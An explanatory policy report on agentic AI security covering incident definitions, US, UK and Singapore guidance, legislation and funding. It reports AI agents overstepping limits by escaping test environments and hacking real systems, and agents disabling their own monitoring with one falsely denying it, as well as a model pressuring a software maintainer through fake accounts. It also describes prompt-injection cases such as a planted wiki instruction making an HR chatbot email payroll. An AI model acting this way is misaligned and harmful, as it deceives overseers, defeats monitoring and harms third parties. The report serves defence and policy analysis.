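The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the five-country guidance with CISA and NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies group the risks under five headings and illustrate each with a fictional organisation.

They stress privilege most. For example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to trust all of the purchasing agent's output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the purchasing agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

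Design and configuration risks arise when a system is put together carelessly. In the example, an agent sorts customers' support requests and looks up their accounts. The company has added an outside scheduling component without checking what access it gets, and the system checks permissions only at start-up, then reuses the result. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent can still use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The agent isn't isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them.

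Under the heading of behaviour, the agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a server running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require restarts. In their longer example, a dishonest employee asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. This example fits the heading poorly, since the agent did exactly what he asked. It should not have taken orders about the logs from someone with no authority over them, which is a privilege problem.

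Structural risks arise from the connections between agents. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes several agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system slows down. Some parts fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented answers that other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the group.

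The last heading, accountability, covers a wrong payment or record that several agents produced together. Each agent made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can establish which agent or design choice caused the error.

One event can fall under several headings. The theft of the price list was a behaviour risk because the assistant obeyed planted text, and a privilege risk because it could open the drive while reading a stranger's email. The headings work well as a checklist for a company planning to install an agent, but a tally of incidents by heading would count many of them twice.

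### Advice to organisations that deploy agents

The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations ask whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it.

An organisation that goes ahead should extend an agent's access and independence in stages, and withdraw them when something goes wrong. The employee's assistant might start by summarising mail, later draft replies, and eventually send some to colleagues. At each stage the organisation decides which actions need a person's approval, based on their likely impact and whether anyone can reverse them. The agent must not decide this itself. Any request to delete logs should need a person's approval, which would have stopped the dishonest employee. Agents should also not be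 able to alter their own logs.

For important actions, the agencies want the system to issue credentials at the moment of use and a central service to check every request against current policy. These measures address the remembered permission in the support example. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask when they are uncertain.

The advice to stick to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. Several of the examples involve agents that handle money, and the agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, by having several agents agree and then a person consent. The agencies probably expect organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise. But a security manager can't tell from the guidance whether to refuse a purchasing agent or just supervise it closely. CISA and NSA also work for an administration whose March cyber strategy promised to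 adopt agents rapidly for network defence, which is not low-risk.

The agencies would let several agents approve a moderate-stakes action by agreeing on it, without human sign-off, but this adds little protection if all the agents run the same model.

The agencies warn that the results of current security tests may change when a tester slightly rewords the input, and that gaps in the tests make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They ask researchers for better tests and shared intelligence on threats. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control rather than of a component.

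An engineer using the method lists the losses that must not happen and maps who or what controls each action. She then asks when taking an action, omitting it, or taking it at the wrong time would be dangerous. For the assistant, sending a file is dangerous whenever the file is confidential and the recipient is outside the company. The method has much in common with the consequence-driven engineering that FDD recommended, and both depend on someone thinking of the loss beforehand.

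### Agents that attacked real systems

The October practices followed accidents at AI developers over the summer. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened, but poor monitoring makes the number hard to establish. Mario Vuksan's opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) traces the disclosures to an OpenAI case in July. He argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the components developers take from others.

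OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

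In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

The other well-documented case occurred in July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyber misuse off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

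The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make attacks less frequent, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Telling an agent a fact differs from forbidding an action, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on written instructions alone. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. Part of the improvement may therefore be a reaction to being tested and may not carry over to ordinary use.

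### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator set to define the scope of the task or to keep people in charge. An incident can happen in development, testing or normal use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation.

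A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent in a test looks for a way onto the internet and only the firewall stops it, the developer has probably had a near-miss.

Prompt injection falls outside the definition of a control incident because an attacker's instruction still counts as an instruction. The agencies explain that in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. Other control incidents involve no break-in, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery.

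The exclusion makes practical sense because the two problems have different remedies. After a hijacking, the company looks for the planted text, blocks its source and reduces the agent's access. If the agent acted without instruction, there is no outside source to block, and any other copy of the model might do the same thing, so investigators have to examine the model, its instructions and perhaps its training.

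A company may not know at first whether its agent was hijacked or exceeded its instructions. A planted instruction can sit in an agent's memory for weeks, so nobody can rule out an attacker without checking everything the agent has read. An incident can also involve both problems. For example, a stranger's email might tell the agent to fetch a price list from a drive that turns out to be locked, and the agent might then use an administrator's password it finds in an old message, which the attacker never asked it to do. The agencies say only that they do not treat injection as the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the company would be wise to follow both sets of procedures until it knows more.

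A press release by NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That description would cover a hijacked assistant, which the full definition excludes. It might not cover an agent that disabled its own monitoring but affected nothing else, which the full definition includes. A company that relied on the press release could therefore report the wrong events.

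The agencies have also not settled what counts as "significant". They leave a common way of scoring severity to future work, and until they produce one, a developer's count of control incidents will depend heavily on the threshold it chooses.

### From preparation to recovery

The ten practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises them and notes that they apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The UK institute's test involved reduced safeguards. Tests of hacking ability often require this, because otherwise they would measure the model's refusals more than its skill.

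The two practices on preparation cover technical controls and staff readiness. Many of the controls are familiar, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network destinations, but others are specific to agents. Developers should limit messages between agents to approved channels, use each test machine only once, and look for places where an agent could leave something behind for later. They should look especially closely at any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model unobserved.

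The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently. This makes small errors more serious. If someone leaves a test network connected to the internet, a capable agent working on a hard task may well find and use the connection, which an ordinary program would never notice.

For detection, developers should monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors. OpenAI's two cases show why the monitors need protection. According to CyberScoop, the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models in a test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies do almost exactly that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Companies will therefore have to choose which records people read.

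The response stage consists of gathering evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity, which can conflict. If each test runs on a machine that the developer deletes afterwards, stopping the agent quickly may also destroy the record of what it did. The developer can avoid this by copying logs during the test to a separate system that the agent can't reach.

The only recovery practice is to check and strengthen the containment before letting agents run again. CyberScoop reports that senior executives are supposed to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have explained the risks to them. Their involvement should help when a team under a release deadline wants to restart before it understands what went wrong.

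### Reporting to victims, governments and the public

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Affected parties need to know quickly which accounts and files the agent accessed, so that they can change passwords and check for damage. A government can compare reports from many companies and spot patterns that no single company could see. Other developers and the public need enough detail to learn from the failure, but they can wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability.

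In the Medicare case, the government didn't know about the breach for about three months, so it couldn't investigate. If records had been kept for only the 30 days that CNAS suggested, those from June would have been gone by September.

The victim of an agent's actions sometimes notices them before the developer does. For example, the maintainer of a software project may see a burst of pushy comments from new accounts without knowing that they come from an agent in a laboratory. The agencies therefore ask developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report such incidents. Victims can use it only if they know which developer to contact, and an anonymous account doesn't reveal that. Better ways to identify agents would help, but an agent that creates fake accounts is unlikely to identify itself on them.

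Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes has a fair point about who controls the process. The developer judges whether an incident was significant, whom it affected and when to tell them, and it has an obvious interest in the answers. The practices give a conscientious company a procedure to follow without giving victims any right to be told anything.

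Notifying the government is voluntary too. Britain is planning its own incident regime, and the United States has been preparing a mandatory rule for cyber incidents in general. The US rule, under a 2022 law, would require operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) shows that officials had already missed one deadline. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review in November.

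Even after it takes effect, the rule will fit control incidents poorly. If a laboratory's agent breaks into a power company, the power company has the duty to report it, but may not know that an agent was responsible. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything, that may not count as a cyber incident. Mascellino also reports that CISA has added details from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to its incident form. These details can show how an intruder got in, but not whether anyone instructed it to.

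It is also unclear who should report an incident when a company's assistant runs on another company's model. In its November report on the May workshop, NIST lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work, along with sharing information about incidents.

### Three cases under both documents

Suppose a company has three accidents. In the first two, its confidential price list leaks. In the third, two finance agents pay the same invoice because neither has access to the other's records.

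| Case | Five-country guidance | October practices |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send him the price list | Behaviour risk, made worse by excessive privilege | A cybersecurity incident, not a control incident |
| The assistant sends a supplier the price list to win his agreement | Behaviour risk | A control incident, if significant |
| Two agents pay one invoice twice | Structural and accountability risk | Probably not a control incident |

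The documents overlap most on the case where the assistant sends the list to the supplier. Nobody told it to, and the company clearly didn't want it to, so an implicit policy is enough even if no one had written a rule. However, the employee's company only uses the agent, and the October practices are mainly for developers and testers. In its press release, NSA "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them, but much of the advice on test machines and model weights would have little relevance to an office.

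The double payment is harder to classify, but it is better described as a malfunction. Each agent followed its operator's instructions and stayed within its permissions. Even if "pay each invoice once" counts as an implicit policy, it neither limits the scope of the task nor protects human oversight, which the definition requires. The five-country guidance is more useful here because it recommends a single log of all exchanges between agents, where someone could find the second payment.

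The October practices on notifying affected parties don't apply to the hijacking, because it isn't a control incident. The five-country guidance advises companies to prepare for compromised agents and share threat intelligence, but it has no equivalent steps for notifying outsiders harmed by such an agent. Privacy law might have required the company to tell customers if the assistant had leaked their personal data, but a leaked price list could hurt a business partner without triggering any such duty.

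Neither document offers much guidance for people who own no agents, such as the maintainer Claude Mythos 5 tried to pressure. NIST's workshop report is broader than either, covering attacks on AI systems together with misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST's January request also put hijacked and uncompromised agents under one heading. But the workshop report collects participants' views as a step toward future work, so it has few instructions for a company dealing with an incident today.

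### CISA's advice on intrusions carried out by agents

In December, CISA distributed an alert about attackers who use agents to break into other people's systems. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November, describes tools that use language-model agents to automate parts of an attack, and names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Their use is neither a hijacking nor a control incident, because the agents follow their operator's instructions.

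CISA has responded to "numerous" intrusions using AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, but a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). With two such tools, Artex and Cairn, an attacker describes a goal in words and agents turn it into commands. The FBI says that Artex lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once, and Microsoft has seen Chinese state-backed groups use Artex too.

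CISA says these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more organisations, so most of the advice is standard. Organisations should take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates promptly, use logins that resist phishing, and divide their networks so that an intruder can't reach everything. They should also watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

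The advice on containment is based more on the speed of agents. CISA wants organisations to name people who may take preapproved and tested steps during an attack, such as cutting off part of a network. Greig reports that Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers chose a target and gained privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. If only a manager who arrives at eight can approve a shutdown, the organisation's other preparations may do little to limit an attack that starts at midnight.

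In Countershift, a six-step plan published at about the same time, the FBI also tells organisations to decide in advance who has authority to act. Several security executives welcomed the advice but thought it insufficient, according to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos called it late, and said that a small water utility may have someone awake at 2 a.m. who doesn't know which machines he can disconnect without stopping the water. Thomas wants the government to pay for monitoring that small operators can share and for regional teams who understand industrial equipment. Security companies would benefit from such spending, but his example is convincing, because a utility without qualified night staff can't follow advice that requires someone to act at night.

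Greig cites incident-response firms that saw 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. These figures don't separate attacks by agents from other attacks, so they can't show how much of the increase agents caused.

### What is voluntary and what might become binding

The five-country guidance, the October practices and CISA's alert are voluntary for companies. They recommend work but do not fund it, so none of them is a programme. However, CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, and its alert refers to one on how to prioritise security updates.

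The White House added some pressure with its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter discusses the accord in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (November 2026). Under the accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

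Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against. The October practices also recommend independent auditors, and the accord makes that recommendation harder for the six companies to ignore, because outsiders can see whether they met the deadline. The accord puts no such pressure on the many other organisations that build or run agents.

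A legal duty would need legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would require:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
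- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Approval before release would have done little about this summer's escapes, because many happened while companies were still testing. Evaluators inside the companies would have a better chance of noticing them. The liability rule comes closest to addressing Parnes's complaint, because a victim could seek compensation whether or not the developer chose to report the incident.

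That rule would also need to say clearly whether a hijacked agent's actions count as unintended, the question on which the two guidance documents differ. When a stranger's email makes an agent attack a third party, the stranger intended the attack, but neither the developer nor the user did. If the law treats the attack as unintended, developers will pay for hijackings they can't fully prevent and have a strong reason to restrict what their agents can do. If it doesn't, a developer facing a claim will have a reason to look for an attacker to blame. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

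## The United Kingdom's measures and funding

Britain may impose legal duties on AI companies sooner than the United States, because in October 2026 its government proposed adding an AI clause to a cyber security bill already in Parliament. That month the Treasury also announced more than £600 million for AI. Much of it will pay for using AI to defend computer systems or detect diseases, and none of the main sums is specifically for securing agents.

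### What the AI minister announced

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK must prepare for serious incidents in which agents behave unexpectedly or exceed their instructions (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The measures he listed included both firm decisions and ideas that ministers had only begun to consider.

The firmest decision was to extend a programme in which officials use advanced AI to look for flaws in government systems. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The programme doesn't make AI agents harder to hijack, but each repair removes a flaw that a hijacked or runaway agent could use to get into those systems.

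The UK AI Security Institute had also begun testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but they can test an unreleased American model only if its developer and the American government let them.

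Narayan was less definite about incidents involving agents. Early in his statement he promised to "establish a specialist capability" to respond to them, but later he said only that the government was "developing our plans" with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the AI Security Institute and the department responsible for digital policy. He named no budget, leader or completion date.

One of his aims for the plans was to support people harmed by an agent. Parnes had criticised the American practices for neglecting victims, so the British plans could improve on them by offering practical help, such as a contact who can find out which developer's agent was responsible.

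Narayan also said the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help with verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. He said ministers were "considering" changes to the bill.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill updates 2018 regulations on the security of networks and information systems, and covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the bill had reached report stage in the House of Commons by May 2026 and was then carried over into the new session. By 12 October it was in the House of Lords.

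The government wanted to see whether the bill could cover loss of control, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and reviews to help other organisations learn from a failure. A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

That wording is narrower than the American definition of a control incident. An agent that switches off its own monitoring would fit both. An assistant that sends a supplier the confidential price list and leaves a clear record of it would fit only the American one, because it has broken an implicit policy without evading anyone. The British wording comes from a press release and isn't a legal definition, but if the final rules followed it, they would miss many ordinary ways in which agents exceed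 their instructions.

Near misses are even harder to define. Suppose a hospital runs 50 agents that each make 200 tool requests a day, and its software refuses 1% of the requests. That makes 100 refusals a day, nearly all of them trivial, such as an attempt to open the wrong folder. One might be an agent trying an administrator's password that it found in an old email. A regulator that required hospitals to report every refusal would get mostly useless reports, but if it let them choose what to report, it might never learn about the password. A workable rule would probably be based on what would have happened if the request had gone through.

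Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident. She also wanted organisations to monitor agents while they run, because incidents were coming to light months late. A duty to report does little good while nobody knows about the incident. Baker's company sells security products, but the Australian Medicare case supports her argument for monitoring.

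#### The October amendment

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) gives a much more alarming account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd. Smith writes that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. It could apply to companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier.

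The two accounts are compatible, since a government can introduce a broad power for a modest purpose. Secondary legislation would then set the real limits. Ministers write it, and Parliament can normally approve or reject it but not amend it. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is therefore strong. The government tabled the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, and Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

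Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to foreign models. The piece cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The concern is reasonable because Britain has no frontier developer of general-purpose models. But those delays predate the clause, so the figures don't measure how many more it would cause.

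If Smith has read the clause correctly, it leaves an odd gap. Suppose an agent that a developer is testing breaks into a British hospital that has never bought anything from that developer. The hospital would come under the bill because it provides an essential service. But the developer isn't the hospital's supplier, so the government could reach the developer only if that developer supplied some other essential service. The clause would therefore cover a hospital's own agents better than the escapes from test environments that prompted much of this year's concern.

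#### Calls for a kill switch

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that members of the House of Lords had already called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. An executive at Okta, which sells identity software, later asked the government to consider kill switches as part of the bill. Narayan didn't take up the idea in his statement.

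A shutdown order could work well against a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can stop serving it, but it would not stop a copy that an attacker has downloaded. It could also cause an emergency if hospitals relied on the model, so a shutdown power would need a plan to keep essential services running without their agents.

### Why an agent incident might outrun the response

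The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It gives the brief reason that agents can perform complex tasks with little human supervision. Narayan adds that people are using them more widely and overseeing them less.

Suppose an update causes a popular model to delete backup files whenever a computer runs short of space. Thousands of organisations have agents built on this model, and the update reaches all of them on the same morning. By the time officials call a meeting, the agents may have deleted backups in hospitals, banks and councils that are otherwise unconnected. A burst water main, by contrast, affects one area, and engineers can usually see where the water is coming from.

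The evidence for speed is fairly good. The intruders in the Canadian cloud attacks needed under three hours, which may be less time than officials take to assemble a response team.

The evidence that an incident would spread widely is weaker. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that hijacked one model often worked on others, so a single malicious text could affect customers of several vendors. But organisations give their agents different tools and permissions, so the same faulty update would delete backups in one hospital and produce an error message in another, where the agent has no permission to delete anything. The best-documented cases so far, the Medicare breach and the UK institute's July test, each had one main target.

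An incident can also cause damage quickly and go undetected for a long time, as the Medicare breach did. British planners will therefore need ways to detect agents' actions as well as people ready to stop them. Someone will also have to decide which developers to call when nobody yet knows whose agent is involved.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The NCSC helped to write the five-country guidance on adopting agents and published its own further advice in August, after several incidents in which models did things nobody had authorised. According to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, the NCSC advises organisations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, work out how someone could misuse its prompts and tools, and avoid relying only on the safeguards built into the model.

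For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends running the agent in an isolated environment with access only to essential resources. The network should allow only connections on an approved list. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. Staff should log its activity, watch high-risk work as it happens and be able to stop the agent immediately.

The network rule wouldn't have prevented the theft of the price list, because the file left through the company's mail server, which the rule would have to allow. Limiting the assistant to essential resources would have prevented it.

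A stop button also needs preparation, because ending the assistant's current session may not cancel a task it has scheduled for later or passed to another agent.

The NCSC's guidance comes with no funding. The centre expects to revise it as the technology changes, and it wants organisations to keep reassessing how much autonomy their agents should have.

### What the £600 million will buy

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced its AI package. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the total at around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the individual amounts and gets £621 million, though the government did not present that figure as a total.

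| Item | Amount | Is it for securing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | No |
| Tracking pathogens and developing countermeasures | £65 million | No |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Partly, but with no published share |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | No, it uses AI to find flaws in other systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Mainly no, it uses agents for defence |
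| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | No, it invests in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI research and procurement | £60 million | Possibly some |
| Local partnerships, economic research, chip design academy and a prize | £86 million | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity work up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support. This isn't government spending or cash, so it doesn't belong in the total.

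The £415 million in EconoTimes' headline covers biosecurity, the two cyber projects and the AI Security Institute. It is a fair figure for security spending that involves AI, but very misleading for spending on the security of AI agents, since £165 million of it goes to biosecurity.

#### Agents as defenders

The two cyber projects will share £130 million. The vulnerability centre will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure, according to Stan (2026) in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Before the package, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had presented the shield as a national defence against hostile states and AI-powered attacks and asked AI companies to help build it, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’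 to protect against AI cyber threats*.

The Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. A company might use some of the money to build a product that protects agents, but the fund has no stated requirement that it do so.

The government will also "scope" a regulatory sandbox for agentic security tools, meaning it will work out what the sandbox should look like but has not yet committed to opening one. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. It is different from the isolated computer systems, also called sandboxes, in which developers test agents.

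Stan notes that the Treasury hasn't said when it will deploy the Shield's tools or how far they will act without human oversight. These omissions matter because a defensive agent that can disconnect computers is itself a valuable target for hijacking. The NCSC's blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have to keep their systems running, while attackers can risk crashing them.

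Ideally, part of the Shield's budget would fund tests of whether its own agents resist hijacking. The sandbox could be used for such tests if participating companies had to let outsiders attack their tools and publish how often the attacks worked.

#### The AI Security Institute's share

The institute will get a further £120 million for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. Some of this will almost certainly help secure agents, because the institute helped design the Gray Swan competition and write CAISI's hijacking attacks. But the institute studies the risks of advanced AI in general, and the government hasn't said how much of the money must go to work on agents.

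The institute's new funding is large for a public body working on AI security. The government's earlier Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of intelligence agencies, universities and companies, started with £8.22 million, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. The new funding is nearly 15 times as much, but it isn't clear how many years it has to last. Among the large sums, EconoTimes gives a period only for the £23 million for economic research, which covers three years.

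None of the package is explicitly set aside for securing agents. The institute's £120 million, the £60 million for research and procurement, and the Shield's £25 million challenge fund could pay for some of this work. Together they come to £205 million, or about a third of the package. That is the most that agent security could receive, and it will almost certainly receive far less.

### Research and purchasing aimed at agents

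Other British funding is more clearly connected to agents. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Scaling Trust, which includes a planned arena for testing agents, and helps fund the $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety. Both deal with agents with different owners.

The government is using its purchasing power for products closer to sale. On 31 August it opened the first four competitions under a £100 million research and procurement scheme run by Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* lists "Agent security and resilience testing" as one of the four. Sovereign AI is running it with the NCSC to find technology that helps organisations understand and reduce the risks of increasingly capable agents.

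The scheme pays for demonstrators, meaning technology that is past early research but not yet proven in real use. Winners will work with government departments and keep the intellectual property they create, and they can receive some payments in advance. The scheme suits a start-up that has a promising way to test agents but no customers. It won't do much to solve the basic problem that models can't reliably tell instructions from data, because no company has a nearly finished solution to demonstrate.

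The government hasn't published a sum for the agent competition, which is one of four. The other three cover health service productivity, efficient computing and defence. An equal split of the original £100 million would give each £25 million, but the government expects to launch further challenges under the scheme, so the agent competition's share may well be lower. It is also unclear whether the £60 million announced in October adds to the £100 million or includes part of it.

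The competition has responsible bodies, a funded scheme and a demonstrator that the winners must produce, which is just enough to meet the definition of a programme.

#### The Conscium pilot

The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, the government's venture fund for national security and defence, is supporting a pilot with the British company Conscium. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2 December 2026) describes how Conscium's platform, VerifyAX, would help departments decide whether an agent is fit for a particular job.

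VerifyAX puts the agent into conversations with computer-controlled characters, such as a helpful colleague or someone who tries to mislead it. A separate AI model scores the agent's performance, and human reviewers can read the conversation to see what led to a poor score. Some tests include a request for a detail that can't be established from the source material. An agent preparing an intelligence briefing should then admit the gap, and it fails if it invents a plausible answer.

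Departments can repeat the tests after the model or its instructions change. This is close to the agent versioning proposed in the 2025 research map. The pilot will also examine whether continued monitoring can detect such changes once the agent is in use.

These comparisons need more tests than one might expect. Suppose an agent invents an answer 5% of the time when it should admit ignorance, and each test is independent. The chance that it passes 20 tests without a single failure is

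0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

At a 5% failure rate, a department would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If an update doubled the rate to 10%, the department would need around 430 tests before the update and 430 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Simulated characters make that many conversations affordable, which is an advantage over human testers. But nobody is likely to read 860 transcripts, so the department would depend heavily on the AI model that scores them and would need to check a sample of its scores by hand.

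The tests seem better suited to finding unreliable agents than ones that could be hijacked. A character who tries to mislead the agent resembles an attacker, but Computing & Business mentions no tests in which someone hides instructions in a document. Such tests would be among the most important for an agent that reads intercepted or submitted material. Conscium says that VerifyAX can certify an agent for a role, but a department should check whether the certificate covers these attacks before relying on it.

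Neither the fund nor Conscium has announced a budget, an end date or a required report for the pilot. The pilot is therefore not yet a programme, but it is one of the few British measures in which government departments could soon test actual agents.

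## Singapore's proposals and the wider international research agenda

By May 2026, Singapore's agencies had worked with Google to test AI agents before relying on them, and had also been writing guidance for companies. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA), the digital industry regulator IMDA, and GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, did most of this work. British departments may soon run similar tests.

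### The discussion paper with FAR.AI

In October 2025, CSA and FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published the discussion paper *Securing Agentic AI*. They propose rating AI systems on several scales, such as how complex a system's goals are and how independently it works, instead of drawing a sharp line between agents and other systems. These ratings help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent, but they don't help a legislator, who has to specify which systems a rule covers.

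CSA and FAR.AI describe three ways in which agents add to the risks of ordinary software and chatbots. Agents have more parts to attack, including their memory and custom-built tools. They can take harmful actions if an attacker hijacks them, if they misunderstand the user, or if training gave them unintended goals. They can also leak data, either through a tool or by revealing too much to someone. The list does not cover agents that criminals build for attacks.

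In the paper's main example, an attacker edits the "Laptop Setup" page of a company's internal wiki. He adds hidden instructions for the company's HR chatbot to email last month's payroll file to an outside address whenever someone asks about payroll. Later, an employee asks how to check her payslip from her laptop. The chatbot finds the page, follows the hidden instructions and uses a valid login to send the file.

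This attack is harder to prevent than the price-list theft in one respect. The planted text was on the company's own wiki, so restricting the chatbot to mail from known senders would not have stopped it. The text could also have stayed there for months before an innocent question triggered it.

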